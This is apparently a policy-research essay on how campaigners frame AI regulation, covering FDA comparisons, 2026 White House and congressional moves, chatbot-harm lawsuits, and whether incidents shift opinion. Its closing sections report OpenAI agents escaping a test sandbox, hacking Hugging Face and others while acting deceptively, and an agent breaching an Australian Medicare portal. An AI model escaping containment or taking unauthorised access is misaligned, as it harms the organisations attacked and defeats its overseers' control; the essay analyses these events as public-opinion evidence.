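The table doesn't show that mentioning the FDA lowers support, because the questions differ in much more than the comparison. For example, some are about a new federal agency and others only about rules. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities used almost the same wording and still got results 15 points apart, so differences between pollsters and dates can evidently be larger than any effect a comparison is likely to have.

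Rethink Priorities' results suggest that people don't need to be frightened to support FDA-like regulation. In the same poll, an estimated 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. If 70% supported regulation, at least 42% must have supported it despite having little or no worry. People who worried more, or thought extinction more likely, tended to support regulation somewhat more, but these links were weak enough that they could be due to chance. This is good news for campaigners who want broad agreement, but it also means that many supporters had no strong reason to act.

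None of these polls randomly varied whether respondents saw the comparison, so they cannot show whether it adds support. Neither Seismic's message test nor Social Change Lab's trial included a message making such a comparison.

A simple experiment, still missing, would show every participant the same proposal, that an independent body must test the most capable AI systems before release. One group would read only this, and the others would also read that drugs, food or aircraft face similar checks. With about 900 people in each group, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in support from 80% to 85%.

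They should also ask how dangerous AI seems and whether people prefer approval before release or inspection afterwards, since the food comparison might lead people to choose inspection, the weaker rule. Half of each group could then read the argument that an "FDA for AI" would cause delays and help China. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any advantage lasts.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

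In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the White House began to consider vetting such models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said that future AIs should reach the public only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

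The plan was much weaker than the comparison with the FDA suggested. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked draft order under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before release. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. It also assigned the testing to the National Security Agency, which works in secret, whereas the FDA is a civilian regulator that consults the public on its rules and has to defend its decisions in court.

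Even so, Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May after calls from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and his former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that kept the ban on mandatory licensing and cut the 90 days to 30 (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Axios reported that Sacks had pushed for the ban (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). He then cited it as proof that the order would not become an "FDA for AI", which NewsBusters reported with approval (*Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). A month later another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said in an interview that "There will not be an FDA for AI" and that such an agency would put "sand in the gears" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for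 AI'*, 2026).

By then the government was already controlling releases. On 12 June it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 8 July, five days after Krishnan's interview, news came that the administration had cleared a wider release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that no law established. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by 10 September.

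So the label failed politically, while a secretive version of the practice went ahead. The comparison gave Sacks and his allies a short, familiar phrase for what they opposed, but it may not have caused the backlash, because they would probably have fought mandatory testing under any name. The Institute for Family Studies had found 82% support two weeks before the cancelled ceremony, but this evidently didn't make cancelling it seem too risky.

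Congress has since moved closer to the idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Sponsors of another, the SAFE AI Act, have used the same reasoning as the comparison without naming the FDA. Jacobs said that "No industry gets to police itself", and her Republican co-sponsor Celeste Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. Leaving out the FDA may be safer, since the argument still puts the burden of proof on the seller but gives opponents no unpopular agency to attack.

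### Objections

Conservatives who distrust federal agencies may not want another one. Rethink Priorities' poll provides some support for this. Democrats favored FDA-like regulation more than Republicans did, while the parties did not differ over a pause in AI research. The agency could explain the difference, since the pause might not have involved the government at all. But most Republicans in the Maryland survey supported a test before use, and 68% supported a new federal agency for AI.

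Support for a proposal seems to depend more on who sponsors it than on which agency is involved. When the Institute for Family Studies described vetting as a White House proposal, Trump voters supported it more than Harris voters did. When it asked about safety testing without mentioning the White House, the two groups supported it equally. Researchers have separately used dials to record conservatives' reactions as they listen to messages.

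Opponents also say that drug-style approval is too slow. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of technology regulation, called an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for "technological stagnation". A new drug often takes ten years or more to develop, while AI companies replace their models within months. Supporters can reply that research and trials take up most of those years, not the FDA's review, and that the agency can move fast when it has to, as when it authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after receiving the application.

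This answer works well in a debate, but probably not as a slogan. The draft order proposed a voluntary 90-day period, and Trump still feared it would be a "blocker". The public may be more patient. In the Maryland survey, majorities found many opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that regulation would stifle innovation, and still supported the rules.

Capture by large firms is a more serious problem. Companies with big legal departments cope with licensing more easily than small rivals, which is one reason to be wary when Altman asks for it. The AI Now Institute also fears "check-box certification", in which a company meets the formal requirements but little changes. Exempting less capable models would protect most small developers, but it wouldn't stop the largest companies from shaping the tests.

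Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, adds that a government could use approval to punish companies it dislikes. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, he opposes FDA-style approval for AI. Yet he considers the administration's improvised controls worse in some ways, because the FDA at least has to follow an established process and give technical reasons. His concession supports the comparison with drug regulation, since it suggests that the FDA's procedure may appeal even to people who dislike regulation.

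Finally, a familiar comparison could make an unusual danger seem routine, as the psychometric paradigm predicts. Comparing AI to drugs also implies that a company can sell its product after enough testing. That helps campaigners who want testing before release, but it weakens the case of those who want to prohibit superintelligence and believe no test could make it safe.

Campaigners could reduce this risk by choosing a more frightening comparison. The Maryland survey also found that 77% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, supported an international agency for large-scale AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Nuclear inspection is also a familiar institution, and few people associate it with harmless products.

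## The view that the public should be shown who is responsible

Accountability framing focuses on something a particular developer has already done, who decided to do it, and who should answer for it. The comparison with drug approval, by contrast, is an argument that AI developers should behave like any other manufacturer. So far, the main users of accountability framing have been bereaved families, their lawyers and state attorneys general.

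Their lawsuits have multiplied quickly, and some now demand limits on frontier AI. But nobody seems to have measured whether showing people who is responsible makes them more supportive of safety regulation. Research on television news suggests that coverage of a single tragedy can lead viewers to blame the victim or the family.

### What a case supplies

Most stories about AI risk have no characters, whereas a trial or an inquest (a coroner's public inquiry into a death) has a victim, a decision and a decision-maker, who may have to answer questions in public.

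Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawyers alleged that the chatbot gave dangerous answers, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a model before Google launched its own. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. A reader may dismiss a dangerous answer as a glitch, but the allegations about testing and blocking concern the company's priorities, which people can judge without knowing how a language model works.

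Florida's attorney general has gone further, filing a complaint that links mass shootings, suicides and children's addiction to OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". No trial has tested these claims yet, but the story is already about the company's conduct.

People may respond more strongly to a risk when they are shown who is responsible for it. In experiments published in 2014, Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin found that people judged the same damage, such as a number of dead birds, more harshly when humans had caused it than when nature had. The psychologist Bernard Weiner argued that anger depends on believing someone could have acted otherwise. In Social Change Lab's British trial, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act. Litigation also gives journalists reasons to return to the subject for years, as they cover filings, hearings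 and rulings.

### One tragedy or a pattern

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished two kinds of television news. Episodic coverage shows a particular case, such as one poor family, while thematic coverage shows a pattern, such as a rising poverty rate. He had people watch a news programme in which he had varied a single report, then asked them to say in their own words what caused the problem and what could reduce it. From their answers, he measured separately who they thought had caused the problem and who should fix it.

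Viewers more often held society or the government responsible for poverty after thematic reports, and poor people responsible after episodic ones. Iyengar argued that viewers look for causes in what a report shows them, and a report about one person mostly shows that person's character and choices. The effect varied by subject, and the type of report made little difference to views on unemployment, which viewers tended to blame on the economy.

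A report on a chatbot-linked death shows a teenager, grieving parents and a phone, so viewers may well ask why nobody took the phone away. Defendants encourage such questions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI replied to the Raines that the chatbot had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. In the California trials over social media and teenagers' mental health, the two sides have fought over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

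Audiences may be inclined to blame the user even before a lawyer makes that argument. The FrameWorks Institute found that Americans tend to think of AI as an objective tool, so when it does harm, they "blame the person using it" and not the company that made it.

Still, Iyengar's result is a reason for caution, but it may not hold for AI. His reports on poor people rarely gave viewers a company to blame, whereas a lawsuit always has a defendant. Single cases can also persuade through emotion. In a 2008 study of mandatory prison sentences, Kimberly Gross found that a column about one prisoner aroused more sympathy and pity than a column about the general problem, and people who felt those emotions were more opposed to such sentences. Apart from the effect of those emotions, the general column was more persuasive. Campaigners would probably do best to tell one family's story, then say how many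 other families have a similar one and which company decision affected them all.

### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

The British case campaigners cite most often is that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide. At the inquest in September 2022, a Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. A Meta executive defended much of what Molly had seen on Instagram. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

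The Online Safety Act became law thirteen months later, but the order of events rules out the inquest as its cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | The government publishes its first proposals on internet safety |
| November 2017 | Molly Russell dies |
| May 2018 | Ministers promise legislation |
| January 2019 | Her father, Ian Russell, speaks publicly about what she saw online |
| February 2019 | Instagram says it will ban graphic images of self-harm |
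| April 2019 | The government proposes a duty of care for online services, with a regulator to enforce it |
| March 2022 | The Online Safety Bill enters Parliament |
| September 2022 | The inquest reaches its conclusion |
| October 2023 | The bill becomes law |

Ministers had promised legislation before most of the public had heard of Molly, and the bill had been in Parliament for six months when the coroner gave his conclusion. Instagram changed its rules within weeks of her father's first interviews, so publicity is a more plausible cause of that change than of the legislation.

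The inquest could have affected what happened to the bill afterwards. Ministers had delayed the bill that summer during a change of prime minister, and it returned to the Commons in December. They added an offence of encouraging self-harm, which the government's law reform advisers had recommended the year before, and later helped bereaved parents obtain data about their children's accounts. They also removed duties concerning legal but harmful material for adults. The protections that survived or grew were the ones that matched the case of a child harmed by what a website showed her. This fits the idea that a tragedy builds support for rules to prevent similar ones, but free-speech objections to the adult duties explain their removal at least as well.

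An English inquest also differs from a lawsuit in that the coroner may not decide who is liable, but must write to people who could prevent further deaths. Because of this duty, an inquest into one death led Walker to write to the government and the companies about broader rules, suggesting among other things that they consider separate platforms for children and adults.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Raine's parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls the following month.

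The case is now one of many. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had ordered courts to handle 13 such lawsuits together, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more. The judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so a verdict may be years away.

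In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced three new suits. It headed the announcement with a parent's statement that because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine". Eight states sued in the same week, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states used the same outside lawyers and large identical passages. The additional suits help with Iyengar's problem, because it is much harder to blame bad parenting for what happened to fifty families than for what happened to one.

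Trippenbach and colleagues found a rise in Google searches for "AI regulation" in August 2025, which is the only measured effect on the public. The timing fits, but Reuters also revealed that month that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and the effects of the two stories cannot be separated using search data. No one seems to have polled the same people before and after they heard about the case.

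A state senator introduced California's bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, after a Florida mother sued a chatbot company over her son's death. The Raine suit, against another company, came seven months later, in the final weeks of the debate. As with Molly Russell, a tragedy gave force to legislation that already existed, which suggests that campaigners need a bill ready before the case that draws attention to it.

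### A lawsuit against development itself

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a California court to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Some of their evidence concerns recent misconduct by AI agents.

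The rest comes from the defendants' leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk has warned of "civilization destruction". Such quotations support the catastrophic framing's claim that the danger is real, and in the lawsuit they also help to show that the companies knew about it and carried on. The plaintiffs write that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

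The suit is an ingenious way to combine the two framings, because it ties the risk of extinction to a decision-maker. But it lacks a victim, since the plaintiffs are organisations that say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Few people will feel as strongly about that as about a child's death. The suit is only weeks old, so it is too early to judge its effect on public opinion or its chances in court.

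Some of the cases that began with harm to children now also address frontier AI. Florida's case began in June with claims about school shooters, self-harm and addicted young users. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The eight states want a court to forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

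Supporters of present-harm framing hope that anger over present harms can turn into action on frontier systems, and these demands are better evidence for that than any survey. But the demands came from attorneys general and their lawyers. It is still unknown whether voters who are angry about chatbots' effects on children also care about self-improving models.

### Showing the people behind the system

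FrameWorks has studied a gentler message about accountability, which explains that people make choices at every stage of an AI system. It published the research in 2026 but ran the three survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults in total, from July 2022 to March 2023, starting before ChatGPT was released. Most of the messages were about bias against minorities and the poor, not catastrophe or dangerous products.

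Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions. One message explained that people choose and clean the training data, design and monitor the system, and interpret its results. A second version added that those people live in a biased society. The FrameWorks Institute reports the following changes compared with the group that read no message.

| Message | Belief | Change |
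|---|---|---|
| Human involvement, two versions | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |

*Some of these changes were only marginally significant, and FrameWorks does not regard the +1.8% as an effect.*

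The changes are small, and all are in beliefs about AI. The surveys also asked about policies, including independent audits and letting citizens sue companies whose AI harms them, but FrameWorks has published no effects on those answers. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, nevertheless advises that talking about power "Increases support for regulation and oversight". The published basis for this seems to be interviews in which people who had heard about power suggested tighter regulation. The interviews make the claim worth testing, but they didn't measure an effect on support.

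In early interviews, FrameWorks compared AI to steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw whose groove runs off course if it is badly set up. The surveys added a shredder and data mining. FrameWorks eventually recommended the echo and the amplifier, partly because people already use both words in everyday speech. Neither metaphor implies that anyone is to blame. The surveys also included two "rigged system" messages, one of which blamed big corporations for putting profits above the public. That message is the closest FrameWorks came to accountability framing as AI campaigners use it, but the published figures don't include its results.

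This advice also conflicts with any campaign about loss of control. FrameWorks recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, without awareness, and considers it a success that this definition pushes "existential fears" into the background. In its guide, it tells campaigners not to describe AI as an unstoppable force or as having intentions of its own. People who accept this may find it harder to believe that a system could evade its developers. Campaigners can avoid the conflict by saying that a company chose to build something it cannot reliably control, which holds people responsible without implying that they control the system.

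### Messages that blame an industry

Tobacco is the best-studied precedent. In 2000 an American foundation launched the "truth" campaign, which told teenagers how cigarette companies had misled and targeted them. Philip Morris's own campaign at the time, "Think. Don't Smoke", treated smoking as a young person's choice. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds and reported in 2002 that those who had seen the "truth" advertisements held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, while those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were more open to smoking.

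In a second study, published in 2005, Farrelly's team estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in smoking among American school students between 1999 and 2002. The smoking rate fell from 25.3% to 18.0%, so the campaign's share was about 1.6 percentage points. That is a large effect for advertising, although neither study randomly assigned who saw the ads.

The gambling industry has its own personal-responsibility messages, such as "gamble responsibly". In *'Gambling products are designed to be addictive'* (Spicer, Peixoto De Andrade and colleagues, 2026), 4,094 British gamblers judged ten messages that challenged this framing. Participants found the messages believable, and the one in the title drew the most positive comments. Messages also got better ratings when participants happened to see them later in the experiment, which suggests that repeating an accusation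 in different words strengthens it. Yet many participants still wrote that gamblers are responsible for themselves. So people can accept that a company designed a product to cause harm and still hold the user responsible.

Neither the tobacco research nor the gambling research measured support for regulation. The tobacco studies tracked smoking, and Spicer and colleagues studied how gamblers received the messages. A teenager can also defy a cigarette company by not smoking, but someone who is angry with an AI company doesn't make frontier systems any safer by giving up its chatbot. An AI campaign would have to turn that anger into support for a rule.

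### How much blame is already there

Many Americans already distrust AI companies. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. It also reports that 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, while 16% wanted the company to have it.

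However, many people had no view. A third couldn't judge the companies' proposals. When asked if they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Distrust of AI companies is widespread but fairly shallow, so specific revelations may still add a good deal to it.

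An accusation that offers no new facts probably changes fewer minds. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 82% of voters already distrusted technology executives to regulate themselves. Telling these voters that companies put profit first would repeat what they already think. Court cases have an advantage because they can force companies to hand over internal documents that outsiders haven't seen.

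There is less polling on developer liability. Verasight reported no question on whether companies should pay for the harm their systems cause. The closest result in Public Citizen's collection is from 2024, when 77% of voters wanted candidates for federal office to be able to sue over AI fakes of their voice or likeness. That question is too narrow to show much about whether voters would make a developer pay for a cyberattack that its model carried out.

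### From blame to rules

Blame concerns harm that has already happened, so it may lead the public to demand punishment afterwards instead of tests before release. Companies do take more care when they expect to pay for ordinary harms, but this incentive is inadequate for the largest ones because, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984, a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. Fear of lawsuits would therefore justify spending only a twentieth of what the danger warrants, and even less if the disaster would leave no one alive to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel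 Weil has proposed compulsory insurance and extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, which would narrow the gap. Court orders that stop a company in advance, such as those Florida and the nonprofits want, would avoid the problem, but judges are wary of granting them.

For frontier AI, accountability framing makes more sense as a way to win testing rules than as an argument for relying on the courts. A campaigner could present a court case as proof that a company should not have been the only one to judge whether its product was safe.

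The lawsuits might still take the place of those rules. A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and it lets politicians feel that someone has dealt with the problem. In tobacco, 46 American states settled with the main manufacturers in 1998, and Congress didn't give the FDA power over cigarettes until 2009. But the Senate had already dropped a tobacco bill months before the settlement, so the lawsuits filled a gap legislators had left. The same seems true of AI, since states turned to the courts while the Trump administration was declining to regulate on a large scale. Lawsuits can also make companies more supportive of general rules. After Florida asked for its order, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". He also said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, although the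 timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit was the reason.

Naming villains can also divide the political parties, and FrameWorks invites this by addressing its guide to "progressive movements". The lawsuits have not caused such a split so far. Florida's attorney general is a Republican, as are seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October.

A harder problem is that a catastrophe might have no single culprit. Each developer can say that if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would take the lead, and each may be right. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. Suing five companies at once is a partial answer. A court order against all of them would remove the excuse within the United States, but it wouldn't reach foreign developers or the anonymous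 users of a model that anyone can download.

A message about a race between companies is also closer to what Iyengar called thematic coverage. By his reasoning, it should lead people to hold the government responsible for a solution, which is what a campaign for regulation wants. It may also make them less angry, because nobody in particular chose the race. Campaigners could blame the government instead, since legislators could require every developer to undergo tests at the same time and have so far decided not to. FrameWorks wrote a message saying that the government was failing in its responsibility to the public, but it has not published how people responded.

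## The view that incidents move opinion more than wording does

All four framings depend on people believing someone who is trying to persuade them. Supporters of a fifth view think this limits what any wording can achieve. They argue that an event settles whether the danger is real in a way that competing messages cannot.

Catastrophic framing would gain most from an event, because its main obstacle is doubt that a catastrophe could happen. A rough calculation shows why an incident might succeed where a warning fails. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that developers cannot control their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. She then hears the head of an AI company warn that they can't. She thinks an executive would say so 60% of the time if it were true, but 50% of the time even if it were false, because the warning makes his product sound powerful.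 By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.12

Suppose that, instead of hearing the warning, she learns that an agent has escaped from a test and attacked another company. If she thinks this had a 50% chance when developers lack control and a 5% chance when they have it, her estimate of the probability that they lack control should rise to about 53%.

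These made-up figures also show a weakness in the view. If she believes ordinary software often goes wrong like this, she might replace the 5% with 40%. Her estimate would then rise only to 12%, the same as after the warning. The incident persuades her only if she thinks it is unusual, and somebody may have to explain why it is.

### From an event to a public response

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why accidents that experts consider minor can provoke enormous reactions. Their framework can be summarized in five steps.

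1. **Event.** Something happens that reveals a hazard, such as an accident or the discovery of a leak.
2. **Signals.** People draw conclusions that go beyond the harm itself. When an official resigns on grounds of conscience, for example, they may conclude that managers are hiding something.
3. **Amplification stations.** Scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends pass the signals on. Each of them drops some information, stresses other parts and adds an interpretation.
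4. **Response.** People compare the news with their own values and with what their friends think, then decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.
5. **Ripples.** The response affects other firms, places and industries.

During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days increased fear far beyond Pennsylvania. Nuclear plants around the world then shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

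An incident can also hurt competitors who did nothing wrong. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French makers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it. An incident at one AI company could hurt the others in the same way, which would give them a reason to want rules that reassure customers.

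Kasperson and colleagues expected heavy coverage to increase fear even when it was balanced. They also expected public arguments between experts to further worry people who already feared the hazard. If they were right, an AI company that disputes how serious an incident was may only prolong the alarm.

### Serious hazards that draw little response

The same process can weaken a response, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. One of their examples is radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, but it has never caused anything like the reaction to Three Mile Island. Radon kills people one at a time, years after exposure, with no accident to report and usually no company to blame.

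Attenuation can begin before the public hears anything. In 1984 the same agency was assessing a pesticide called EDB, when the public was very worried about contaminated food and groundwater. It concentrated on those two sources, although it knew that leaded petrol also put EDB into the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from air.

Some AI harms could, like radon, draw little public attention. If AI systems made medical advice slightly worse for millions of people, there might never be a single incident for the news to report. Campaigners who relied on incidents would neglect that kind of harm. Frequent small incidents could also make people used to AI failures because, as Kasperson and colleagues point out, people need to play down some risks to cope with all the ones they hear about.

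### Whether the framework predicts anything

Critics have complained that the framework can describe any reaction afterwards but cannot predict which events will cause one. Its creators themselves called it "fledgling" and left open whether a theory built on it would ever predict public responses. The sociologist Arie Rip worried that researchers would apply it only to risks they thought the public had exaggerated. Other critics said that the word "amplification" implies a true level of risk, known to experts, which the public then distorts. Kasperson and colleagues denied that such a level exists, but most of their examples compare the public's reaction with what experts thought.

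Later research answered part of the criticism. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* analysed 128 hazard events and concluded that amplification strongly shaped their social and economic effects, and that this influence varied systematically with features of the risk and the event. In a 2003 review, members of the original team reported that the number of people exposed to a hazard affected public concern more than the number killed or injured. Blame for incompetent management also mattered. *The social amplification of risk* (Renn, Burns and colleagues, 1992) added that psychological studies of risk do not explain why people notice some features of a risk and ignore others, which depends partly on society and culture.

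Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested what happens when people pass signals on. They gave participants balanced information about a subject that people dread a lot or one they dread less, and had each participant pass a message to the next. The messages became more negative the further they travelled, especially on the dreaded subject. Seeing the original information again did not correct the bias. These results support a specific prediction about chains of individuals, but they don't show which events become big news.

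Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still called social amplification a conceptual framework. It is probably most useful to campaigners as a checklist of what to look for after an incident.

### Alarm without a disaster

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the framework to AI using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that people mostly associated AI risk with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. No AI disaster had happened, and Neri and Cozman attribute the change to experts who took public positions. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for instance, told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race.

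This is evidence against a strong version of the incident view, because well-known people changed the conversation with words alone. But Twitter users do not represent the public, and mentioning extinction is different from supporting regulation. The warnings may also have become less persuasive since 2014, as more of them have come from people who sell AI.

### The Engagious dial tests

Engagious, an American research company, compared the two kinds of evidence more directly in July and August 2026. It held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to rate a script continuously as they listened, showing which passages gained or lost support.

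Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with present harms such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposals including government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch". In July the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

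In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Participants of both ideologies now found the later claims about catastrophe plausible, and many were horrified.

The result fits the calculation above, but it is weak evidence for how much the incident mattered. Engagious does not disclose the number of participants, who paid, or the dial scores. It did not randomly assign people to the July or August script. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped.

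The incident may not have added much support for regulation. In July, participants already supported the six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A believable catastrophe might still make those policies seem more urgent, but Engagious reports nothing about salience or willingness to act. After the August script, conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" and preferred specific measures to more regulation in general. Some liberals doubted the government's competence to enforce the rules.

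Most of the August participants first heard of the incident from a script, so the event itself had not changed their minds. The tests are therefore better evidence for including real incidents in messages than for expecting incidents to change public opinion by themselves.

### Two incidents in 2026

SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* describes the incident Engagious used, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other incident, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

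Details of the Hugging Face incident came out in stages. On 30 July, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agent had also accessed four other services. Four weeks later, OpenAI disclosed more about how the breach had happened and called it a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). OpenAI drew attention to its own failure rather than playing it down, and every disclosure gave journalists a new story. Even so, most participants in the August focus groups knew nothing about the incident.

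The Medicare breach did little direct harm. The agent reached non-public files, but Australia's deputy prime minister said they contained aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, and he called the impact "relatively minor". The government was angry that OpenAI did not notify the agency that runs the portal until September, although the breach happened in June. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the delay was a signal that the managers of the risk were concealing it.

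Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach himself on 23 September and announced a taskforce. The next day, experts called regulation urgent in The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026). The breach soon affected companies not involved in it. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the breach increased scrutiny of data centre approvals and could lead to mandatory breach reporting by AI companies.

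Seven weeks after the disclosure, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that would be able to penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review. One was to consider new criminal laws, perhaps including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

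That is a far stronger response than the Hugging Face incident has had from the US federal government, since Congress has passed none of the bills its members have proposed to regulate frontier AI. But Albanese was already pushing for safeguards, so the breach probably only sped up the policy. Molly Russell's death seems to have had a similar effect on Britain's Online Safety Act.

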